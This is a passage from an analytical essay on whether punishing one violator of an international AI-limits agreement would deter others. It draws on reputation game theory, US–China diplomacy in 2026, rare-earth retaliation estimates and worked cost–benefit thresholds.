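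A narrow sanction under a treaty can therefore avoid most of the conflict, but only if the treaty defines the violation and the penalty in advance, someone other than the sender establishes the facts, and trade resumes once the violator complies. Suppose an AI agreement let its members withhold advanced chips from a state that inspectors had caught cheating. A customer that meant to keep the agreement could keep buying American chips without much worry. It would worry more if Washington withheld the same chips from a rival that had broken no rule.

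Even a well-designed penalty gives some states a reason to depend less on the sender. A government that expects to comply now but might want to leave the agreement in ten years has to think about *v* as well as *w*, and it may start developing its own chips long before it breaks any rule.

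## Deterrence by reputation when few states could violate an AI agreement

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how powerful an AI system a state may build. The United States and China have agreed only to exchange warnings and to keep humans involved in military decisions, and neither has announced any penalty for breaking these promises.

### Where diplomacy stands

At trade talks in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China tell each other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty, and that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

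Xi Jinping's visit to Washington a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, 2026). Both governments then announced that they would set up the channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not define what would count as an incident. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

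Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

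The two governments also disagree about what should come next. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). Asked about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

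China and the United States have so far discussed AI as one item in negotiations that also cover tariffs, coal and rare earths. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the September exchange on AI took place within the two countries' trade consultations. If such talks produced a penalty for violating an AI agreement, either government could later give it up in return for something else, much as Clinton weighed human rights in China against American exports.

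### What treaty proposals say about violations

Researchers have proposed much stricter limits than governments have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities until it can be done safely. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, monitor smaller ones and track all but the smallest groups of advanced chips.

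If a state seemed to be building a prohibited system, members of the agreement would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, members could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by force. They would treat states outside the agreement the same way. These measures are meant to stop the violator, and any warning to others would be a further benefit.

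*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder agreement, which would let developers exceed a computing threshold if they accepted audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a developer to pause. But if a government told its own company to ignore the order, the other members would still have to decide who would punish that government and how much harm to themselves they would accept.

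### Who could violate a limit

The number of possible violators depends on the limit. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used for training in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in a large training run. A thousand of them would reach 10²⁴ calculations in about 29 days. They would cost roughly $30 million, which dozens of governments and hundreds of companies could afford. Reaching a limit 100 times higher in the same time would take 100,000 H100s, and very few states have that many in one place.

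*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of large AI clusters and China about 15%. The sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and owners in some countries may hide more than owners in others, so these shares are approximate.

| Possible violator | What it has | What it needs from others |
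|---|---|---|
| United States | Most large clusters, the leading developers and chip designers | Chips made in Taiwan, Dutch chipmaking machines, Chinese minerals |
| China | The second-largest share of clusters, strong developers and its own chips | Better foreign chips, or access to them abroad |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Money, energy and large data centres under construction | American chips and permission to import them |
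| France, Britain, Japan and South Korea | Skilled researchers and smaller clusters | Mostly American chips |

The states in the last two rows could violate a strict limit on their own territory, but Washington could stop selling them chips. China depends much less on American chips. Bessent said that the best chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to develop their own. He thought China was probably many years behind in making chips, though as an official defending the export controls, he had reason to emphasise the gap.

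If a limit affects only the largest projects, the United States and China might realistically be the only states that could violate it, even if the United States opposed violations by others, with perhaps one or two more able to within a few years.

### Two or three occasions

In the chain-store game, a state does not violate the agreement if it thinks the sender is tough with probability above *b*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of occasions left and *b* is the state's gain from a violation as a share of the harm sanctions would do to it. The table shows this threshold.

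| Occasions left | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.8 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 81% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 73% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 35% |

In the original example, where *b* was 0.5, a 10% chance that the sender was tough deterred the first 17 of 20 states. With only three occasions left, the same 10% chance no longer deters anyone. For AI, *b* is probably also higher, since a government would risk sanctions only for a system it expected to bring great wealth or military power. If *b* is above 1, sanctions do not deter a state even when they are certain to follow.

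An agreement could still deter violations if other states had good reason to think the sender was tough. A government that believed a rival's AI project threatened its survival would probably punish the rival whether or not other states were watching. But deterrence would then come from the sender's obvious interest in this agreement, and punishing an earlier violator would do little to strengthen that deterrence.

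An agreement between the United States and China alone would also have no third member that could be deterred by seeing a violation punished. If China violated it, an American response could still influence China or reassure American allies.

### Governments and separatists

The political scientist Barbara Walter tested whether governments care more about their reputations when they expect more challengers. When one ethnic group demands autonomy or independence, a government may worry that other groups will do the same if it gives way. In *Building Reputation* (2006), Walter finds that governments are less likely to make concessions to one group when many other groups might follow, and when the land those other groups might claim is valuable.

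Her related study *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006) finds that groups are more likely to demand self-determination if the government has already conceded to another group. Together these findings resemble the chain-store argument.

Later research has not consistently supported this. *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (Forsberg 2013) finds no evidence that territorial concessions to one group lead others to start separatist conflicts, in the same country or across its borders. *SDM* (Sambanis, Germann and Schädel 2018) retests Walter's argument using a new list of self-determination movements, including many that earlier data had missed, and finds no support for it.

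The number of ethnic groups is also an imperfect measure of how many challengers a government expects. Countries with many groups may have weaker institutions or more divided governments, and either could make concessions harder whatever leaders think about reputation.

Separatist disputes should be a favourable case for the theory, because all the groups face the same government, want similar things and can easily find out what happened to one another. If researchers still disagree about whether concessions encourage imitators in these disputes, we should not be confident that punishing one AI violator would influence a very different state. And if Walter is right about governments' motives, they will have less reason to make an example of an AI violator, because so few other states could violate the agreement.

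### Whether there are more occasions than states

One state may have many chances to violate an agreement. If inspectors reported on China every three months for ten years, China would have 40 chances. With *b* at 0.9 and a 10% chance that the sender was tough, the model predicts that China would comply as long as at least 22 chances remained, which would be nearly the first five years.

This requires each occasion to be separate. A government that secretly trained a forbidden system for two years would have used up eight occasions before anyone could respond, and might not care about the other 32 if the system worked. A state that faces the same sender repeatedly may also hold out to protect its own reputation, as in Kreps and Wilson's version with two stubborn opponents.

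Inspectors would probably find many more minor breaches, such as a data centre declared late or a delayed inspection, than major ones. Penalties for minor breaches would show that someone was paying attention, but because they would hurt the sender little, they would reveal almost nothing about how it would respond to a secret attempt to overtake every other country.

#### Companies and host countries

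Companies and the countries that host data centres would also be watching, and a violator might need some of them to supply chips, rent out computing power or disguise who was using it. Researchers at Oxford University counted 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025, ten times the number of states that could lead a major violation.

The United States already tries to influence these intermediaries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. If the United States cut off a data-centre company that had helped a violator, other companies would have good reason to fear the same treatment, because they would be in a similar position and punishing them would do the United States little harm.

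In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A trade this large involves enough potential violators for a sender's reputation to be useful. But many of them evidently did not expect to be caught, so a sender's willingness to punish would have mattered little to them.

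Reputation could therefore do more to isolate a violator than to deter one. Isolation would help most against states that need foreign chips, less against China, which has been building its own supply, and hardly at all against the United States, whose companies design the chips and own much of the computing power.

#### Falling costs

Training a system of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so more states will eventually be able to violate a limit on dangerous abilities. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about four and a half years. Faster algorithmic progress or better chips would shorten that time.

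A sender that expected dozens of later violators would have more reason to punish the first one, and this could help deter the first violation.

However, the states that can violate first are also the hardest to punish. If China or the United States broke the agreement in 2028, small states that could follow in 2032 would mainly want to know whether the sender would punish small states. By then, the limit might also no longer matter, because the first violator would already have what the agreement was supposed to prevent. Violations also become easier to hide as they become cheaper. If inspectors could detect only one violation in five, even a sender that was certain to punish every violator it caught would sanction only 20% of them, which would not deter a state with *b* at 0.5.

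#### Other disputes

The sender might also gain from punishing an AI violator if other governments took the punishment as evidence of how it would act in disputes over trade, territory or nuclear weapons. The United States has far more of these disputes than it will ever have over frontier AI.

The evidence is mixed on whether lessons from one issue carry over to another. Kleinberg's results suggest that they can, while research on military disputes suggests that they usually do not. An AI violation might also look unique, since a government could accept great losses to stop a technology that it thought might destroy it, but accept only small ones to protect fishing rights. A response to a more exceptional danger reveals less about how a government would act in ordinary disputes.

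A sender's record in other disputes could also affect whether states violate an AI agreement. A state considering a violation in 2027 would have no earlier AI case to study, so it might look at how the United States enforced sanctions on Russia, including the 2026 waivers. The United States would then enter its first AI dispute with a reputation from earlier sanctions and could do little to change it in time.

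### Saving the means to punish

In the chain-store game, punishing one state leaves the sender just as able to punish the next. Daniel Treisman's *Rational Appeasement* (2004) drops this assumption. If a government has limited resources, fighting an early challenger may leave it too weak to deter or defeat a later one. Giving way to some challengers can then be sensible, even though others are watching.

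Britain did something like this before the First World War. It gave way to the United States in several disputes in the Americas, which let it concentrate its forces against Germany. Spain under Philip IV, by contrast, fought on many fronts in the seventeenth century and exhausted itself.

Suppose voters and allies will tolerate total losses of 10 from enforcing an AI agreement. Punishing a medium-sized violator would cause losses of 4, and punishing a great power would cause losses of 8. If the sender punishes the medium-sized state first, voters and allies will tolerate only 6 more, and the great power knows it can violate the agreement without being punished. If the sender lets the first violation pass, it can still punish the great power. Whether this deters the great power depends on whether it thinks the sender held back to be able to punish a larger violator later or because it was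 weak.

Sanctions use up some resources but not others. If the United States stops selling chips to one country, it can sell them elsewhere and still has chips to withhold from the next violator. But allies may tire of losing markets, and potential targets may find other suppliers after the first case. Treisman's argument applies most clearly to shared, exhaustible resources such as allies' support and targets' dependence on current suppliers.

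A government can more easily decide which challenger to save its strength for when it knows the possible violators in advance than when it faces 20 unknown ones. If it worries mostly about China, it may do better to overlook a minor violation by a Gulf state than to strain its allies' patience by imposing sanctions over it.

### When one violation ends the game

*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo 2025) studies games that can end permanently after any round, with a probability that depends on how both sides have acted. As in the chain-store game, a long-lived player can imitate a type that always carries out its commitment.

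The risk that the game will end has the same effect as impatience. If the game has an 80% chance of continuing after each occasion, the sender can expect only 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 more. Even if the sender cares about the distant future as much as the present, a reputation worth protecting over hundreds of occasions may not be worth protecting over four.

Luo finds that reputation can still work fully under two conditions. The chance that the game continues must be high enough to make keeping the commitment worthwhile, and observers with the same beliefs about the sender must always act the same way. Without the second condition, observers can coordinate on ignoring the sender's reputation, and the sender may get the worst payoff they can force on it.

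When Luo applies this to the chain store, letting a rival in is dangerous because the rival may then drive the company out of business. Fighting keeps the game going, which gives the company another reason to fight. Sanctions would have the same advantage if they could delay a violator's AI project until the violator gave up.

They would be much less useful if the violation itself could end the game. Let *e* be the chance that a violation gives the violator such a large advantage that nobody can impose sanctions on it or make them hurt. Even if the sender is certain to try, the violator will suffer only with probability 1 − *e*, so it violates if

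*b* > 1 − *e*.

Even certain punishment fails to deter once *e* is above 50% if *b* is 0.5, or above 10% if *b* is 0.9. The sender's reputation makes no difference in these cases, because the state already expects the sender to punish.

Nobody knows how large *e* is. If advanced AI changes economies and armies gradually, other states would have years to respond to a violation, and *e* would be close to zero for any one project. It would be much larger if a system could rapidly improve itself or disable other countries' weapons. Leaders might also overestimate *e*. A mistaken belief that one more training run would make them invulnerable would make them just as hard to deter as a correct one.

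This helps explain why Scher and colleagues do not rely on sanctions alone. If a single successful project could end the game, the other members would have to detect it and stop it before it succeeded. A reputation for punishing violators afterwards would be a poor substitute.

### When the violator is the sender or its supplier

The United States is the state most likely to lead sanctions against an AI violator, because so many countries depend on its chips and market. It is also the state best able to violate the agreement. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believed this might be strongly tempted to exceed a limit secretly, or to leave the agreement once its own developers were close to a breakthrough.

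Few states could punish the United States for violating an AI agreement. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold chips, but both rely on American military protection. If a European government imposed sanctions on the United States, its companies might lose access to the chips, cloud services and models they use. American sanctions on smaller violators would not show that any of these governments was willing to accept such losses.

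China could do more, because it could restrict exports of the refined rare earths that American manufacturers need, as it did in 2025. Its ability to do so might discourage an American violation. But the same dependence makes it harder for the United States to punish China. If China violated the agreement, the United States would have to weigh stopping chip sales against losing materials that its chip, car and weapons industries use.

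*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that export controls and AI chips remained in dispute after the November summit. Each government therefore already restricts something the other wants, although neither has yet accepted a limit on AI. If these restrictions stay in place whatever the other side does, they cannot punish it for violating an agreement. To deter violations, the two governments would have to relax some of the restrictions in return for compliance and be ready to restore them after a violation.

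## Whether punishing one AI violation would repay its cost

Suppose an AI agreement exists and the United States has threatened sanctions against anyone who breaks it. Inspectors report a violation, and the violator refuses to stop. Washington gains from imposing the sanctions if

*B* + the sum over later occasions of (*δ* × *g* × *H*) > *C* + *R*.

- *B* is the direct benefit, meaning the harm that sanctions can be expected to prevent by stopping or slowing this violation.
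- *g* is the fall in the chance of a violation on a later occasion if the sender punishes now instead of backing down.
- *H* is the harm that a later violation would do to the sender.
- *δ* is a discount that gives less weight to harm further in the future.
- *C* is the sender's own loss, from both lost trade and retaliation.
- *R* is what the sender loses when customers who have broken no rule start to see it as unreliable.

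*H* does not include harm to other countries. A government may therefore decide against punishing a violation even when the world as a whole would gain from the punishment, unless its allies bear part of *C*.

If there are *N* later occasions, all alike, and the sender does not discount the future, punishing pays when each prevented violation is worth more than

(*C* + *R* − *B*) ÷ (*N* × *g*).

### How much one act changes a record

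Nobody can measure *g* for an agreement that does not exist, but Kleinberg's enforcement score, the share of resisted threats that a sender carried out, is a rough substitute. If targets have already resisted *k* of a sender's threats and another target resists, carrying out the threat leaves the score 1/(*k* + 1) higher than backing down would. That difference is about 0.05 for a sender with 20 earlier resisted threats and 0.17 for one with five.

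In her model the score has a coefficient of 2.346. For an average sender making an unclear threat, whose predicted chance of success is 28.7%, a rise of 0.1 in the score adds about 4.8 percentage points to that chance. One act would then add about 2.3 points for the sender with 20 cases and 8 points for the sender with five. Her predictions for larger changes in the score imply slightly larger gains, about 2.6 and 9 points. The margin of error is wide, from 0.8 to 3.8 points for the sender with 20 cases.

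This calculation is only an illustration, because it takes a result about governments that yield to threats and uses it for governments deciding whether to break an agreement. The effect would also be smaller for a state that had nearly decided what to do. If a state was already 95% likely to comply, the same formula would give an effect of only about half a percentage point for a sender with 20 earlier cases.

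### What a prevented violation must be worth

The table assumes a net cost (*C* + *R* − *B*) of $100 billion and rounds the two gains down to 2 and 8 points.

| Later occasions | Break-even value at 2 points | Break-even value at 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.7 trillion | $420 billion |
| 20 | $250 billion | $63 billion |

With a gain of 2 percentage points on each of three occasions, the sender can expect to prevent 0.06 violations. It would have to make the same sacrifice about 17 times to prevent one, so preventing a violation must be worth $1.7 trillion to repay the cost. If the gain is 2.6 points, that figure falls to $1.3 trillion. If the gain is 2 points but the three occasions come after two, four and six years, discounting at 5% a year raises the figure to $2 trillion.

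A violation that merely gave a foreign company a better product would not do $1.7 trillion of harm to the United States. But American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so a violation with a one-in-50 chance of causing a disaster that cost three years of output would do $1.8 trillion of expected harm.

### A small state with a hidden data centre

Suppose inspectors find 100,000 undeclared chips in a small country, and the United States responds by banning further sales to that country. At $30 million per thousand, the undeclared chips are worth about $3 billion. If other buyers are waiting, American suppliers lose little beyond some delay. Even when the United States blocked a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, so $5 billion is a fairly high guess for *C*. Some other customers might switch to Chinese chips, so let *R* be $10 billion.

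Many countries and companies run data centres that a violator could use, so there might be 20 later occasions for a violation. If punishment lowered the chance of a violation on each occasion by 2 percentage points, preventing one would have to be worth about $38 billion for the punishment to repay its cost, ignoring any direct benefit. At 8 points, the figure would be about $9 billion. Both values are plausible for a project of this size if it could produce a dangerous system.

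The direct benefit may be enough on its own. If the sanctions had an even chance of closing a data centre that would otherwise cause $40 billion of harm, *B* would be $20 billion, which is more than the total cost.

The 20 occasions should not include a violation by China, because punishing a small state at low cost is weak evidence of what Washington would do when the cost was high. The estimate of *C* would also be too low for a small state that could retaliate, for example by cutting oil sales or closing an American base.

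### A great power that supplies essential inputs

If the United States punished China for breaking the agreement, most of the American loss would probably come from Chinese retaliation. China's commerce ministry has already threatened retaliation over a lesser dispute. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies for distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that the ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response.

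The ministry did not say what these measures would be, but restrictions on rare earths are an obvious choice. China introduced them in April 2025, widened them in October and then paused the wider controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that this pause now runs until 10 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports a similar pause for gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. China still bans dual-use exports to American military users. Beijing could retaliate simply by letting the pauses end.

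#### Estimates of the loss

The restrictions of 2025 were too brief to show what a serious cutoff would do. *Global implications of export controls on rare earths*, a European Central Bank study by Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, concludes that the restrictions had no measurable effect on whole economies, although some carmakers temporarily closed factories. The size of the disruption is also unclear. Chinese customs data show a 69% fall in the affected exports to the United States in April and May, while American import data show a 37% fall.

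Estimates of the effects of a longer cutoff therefore come from models. Aguilar and colleagues model a partial ban of 18 months, which would be long enough to use up Western stocks but too short for firms to replace Chinese supplies. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, IMF, 2026) models an 80% cut in all rare-earth supplies, including magnets. *China's Export Restrictions on Rare Earths and Other Critical Minerals* (Akimoto, 2025) models a complete cutoff of Japan for a year.

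| Disruption | Estimated loss of output | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Partial ban for 18 months | United States 0.3–0.6% | Aguilar and colleagues |
| Near-total ban with few substitutes | United States about 2% | Aguilar and colleagues |
| 80% cut, within a year | Japan 1.8%, United States 1.5%, Germany 1.2% | Bogmans and colleagues |
| Complete cutoff for a year | Japan 1.3%, or 3.2% if other critical minerals stop too | Akimoto |

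For the United States, a loss of 0.3–0.6% is about $90–180 billion for each year it lasts, and 1.5% is about $450 billion. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that full controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is much larger because it counts the full value of all goods that depend on the restricted materials, many of which manufacturers would still make by using stocks, recycling or substitutes.

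Bogmans and colleagues find that losses almost disappear over horizons of more than five years, when firms can redesign their products. Nearly all of the difference between their short-run and long-run results comes from how easily firms can replace rare earths with other inputs. Punishing a violation in 2032 might therefore cost much less than punishing one in 2027.

Output figures can also miss part of the loss. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (Rios, Barba and Gianmoena, 2026) compares countries that sanctioned Russia with estimates of how they would have fared otherwise. After the 2022 invasion, consumer prices in the sanctioning countries rose about 7.5% above the estimated path, relative to their 2019–21 level, but output per person showed no clear loss. The extra increase, which includes the effects of Russia's own supply cuts, was larger in countries that had relied more on Russian energy.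 Voters there would have noticed it even where the economy kept growing.

#### What the sender would get for it

Retaliation would hurt China much less at first. Its exports of restricted products were worth just over $11 billion in 2025, according to *Weekly Review 32/2026* (2026) from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. Aguilar and colleagues find that China would actually gain in the short run, because scarcity would raise the price of what it still sold. They also cite estimates that tighter chip controls would reduce Chinese output by less than 0.1%, so stopping chip sales would put little pressure on the Chinese economy, though it could still slow a particular AI project.

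If punishing a violation has a net cost of $180 billion and three occasions for violation remain, the punishment repays its cost only if each prevented violation is worth at least $3 trillion, assuming it lowers the chance of violation on each occasion by 2 percentage points. If it lowers the chance by 8 points, the threshold is $750 billion. At a net cost of $450 billion, the thresholds are $7.5 trillion and $1.9 trillion.

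### Which assumption decides the answer

The next table starts from a net cost of $180 billion, three later occasions, a gain of 2 points and $1 trillion of harm from each violation. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Change | Value of deterring later violations | Net cost | Does punishing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 billion | $180 billion | No |
| Net cost is halved | $60 billion | $90 billion | No |
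| Gain is 8 points | $240 billion | $180 billion | Yes |
| 20 later occasions | $400 billion | $180 billion | Yes |
| Each violation does $10 trillion of harm | $600 billion | $180 billion | Yes |
| Each violation does $100 billion of harm | $6 billion | $180 billion | No |

The harm from a violation is the least certain of these numbers. People who expect advanced AI to be an ordinary technology might put it at a few billion dollars, while people who think it could kill everyone would put it higher than any figure in the table. The estimates of rare-earth losses could not plausibly be wrong by nearly as much, so whether punishing a violation would repay its cost depends mostly on the estimate of harm.

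But greater harm is also a stronger reason to stop the present violation. Let *s* be the chance that sanctions stop it in time. If the present violation would do as much harm (*H*) as a later one, the direct benefit of sanctions is *s* × *H* and the benefit from reputation is *N* × *g* × *H*. With three later occasions (*N*) and a gain of 2 percentage points (*g*), *N* × *g* is 0.06. Stopping the present violation is then the more important reason to punish if sanctions have more than a 6% chance of stopping it.

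Suppose this chance is 20% and *C* + *R* is $180 billion. The direct benefit alone justifies sanctions if a violation would do more than $900 billion of harm. Including reputation reduces this threshold to about $690 billion. Reputation changes the decision only if the harm is between these two figures.

#### Which earlier cases count

How much reputation adds depends mostly on which of the sender's earlier cases other states consider relevant. By 2000, the United States' record in Kleinberg's data probably included around 90 of the 183 refusals. With a record that long, one more case adds about half a point.

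However, no government has ever enforced an AI agreement, so if other states looked only at AI cases, the first one would set the sender's score at either 1 or 0. In Kleinberg's model, having a score of 1 rather than 0 makes a difference of about 38 points. For punishment to repay a net cost of $100 billion over three later occasions, each prevented violation would have to be worth $6.7 trillion if states considered all 90 earlier cases, but only $88 billion if they considered none.

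Research on military disputes supports using the narrower record, while Kleinberg's results on trade disputes support the broader one. The 38-point figure also holds only if observers treat a single case as proof of what the sender will always do. They would more likely weigh it alongside what they knew of the sender's conduct elsewhere, so the first AI case would probably have a larger effect than the ninety-first sanctions dispute, but one much smaller than 38 points.

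### If the sender had never made a threat

The comparison so far has been between punishing and backing down. A government could also have made no threat, which in Kleinberg's data leaves a sender's score unchanged.

A sender that has carried out 14 of 20 resisted threats raises its score by 0.014 if it follows through once more and lowers it by 0.033 if it backs down. Only 30% of the difference between those outcomes is a gain over making no threat. The other 70% is a loss that the sender risked by making the threat. Punishing therefore adds about 0.6 points compared with making no threat, rather than the 2 points it adds compared with backing down, and the break-even value for three later occasions rises from $1.7 trillion to about $5.6 trillion.

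A sender therefore has little reason to make a threat just to carry it out, but much better reason to make one that might work. Suppose a threatened violator has a 40% chance of stopping, that stopping would be worth $200 billion to the sender, and that a refusal would cost the sender $100 billion whether it punishes or retreats. The threat is worth making because its expected gain is $80 billion and its expected loss is $60 billion.

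Avoiding new threats may not protect the sender's reputation under an AI agreement. If members have already promised to respond to violations, other states could treat inaction as backing down.

### Penalties agreed beforehand

Members could instead write into the agreement a penalty that takes effect when inspectors confirm a violation. Its main advantage is that it can deter the first violator, whereas making an example of that violator can deter only later ones.

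Suppose there are four occasions, each with a 30% chance of a violation that would do $1 trillion of harm. If a penalty agreed in advance reduces this chance to 20%, it prevents $400 billion of expected harm. Members impose it only after a violation, so if it costs them $180 billion each time, its expected cost is $144 billion. If they instead wait for the first violation and then punish it as an example, they spend $180 billion to prevent $60 billion of expected harm, assuming the example reduces the chance of a violation by 2 points on each of three later occasions. The ten-point reduction is invented, and the penalty could achieve it only if potential violators believed members would impose it.

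Governments sometimes waive penalties that are supposed to be automatic, as Trump did with the tariffs on buyers of Russian energy. An AI agreement could make this harder by requiring members to vote to suspend a penalty instead of voting to impose it. A member could still refuse to carry out the penalty, but it would then clearly be breaking its own promise.

An agreed penalty can also reduce the sender's losses, because customers who know exactly what leads to a cutoff have less reason to look for other suppliers, which lowers *R*. Governments can also prepare for retaliation. According to the IEA, stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total, or less than $9 billion over ten years. If the stocks halved an American loss of $180 billion, they would be worth buying if the chance of a cutoff in those ten years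 exceeded 10%. Developing other supplies of magnet rare earths would require about $60 billion of investment over a decade, which is less than the low estimate of one year's American losses from a partial ban.

Members could also choose a milder penalty than an embargo. A large economy can gain from moderate tariffs on a target, because they push down the price of what the target sells. In an example in *Bystander on the Fence* (2026), the sender's welfare keeps rising until the sanctions have reduced the target's by about 0.65%. A loss that small would hardly deter a government that expected a decisive military advantage from breaking an AI agreement. An embargo would do the target much more damage, but it would also leave the sender worse off.
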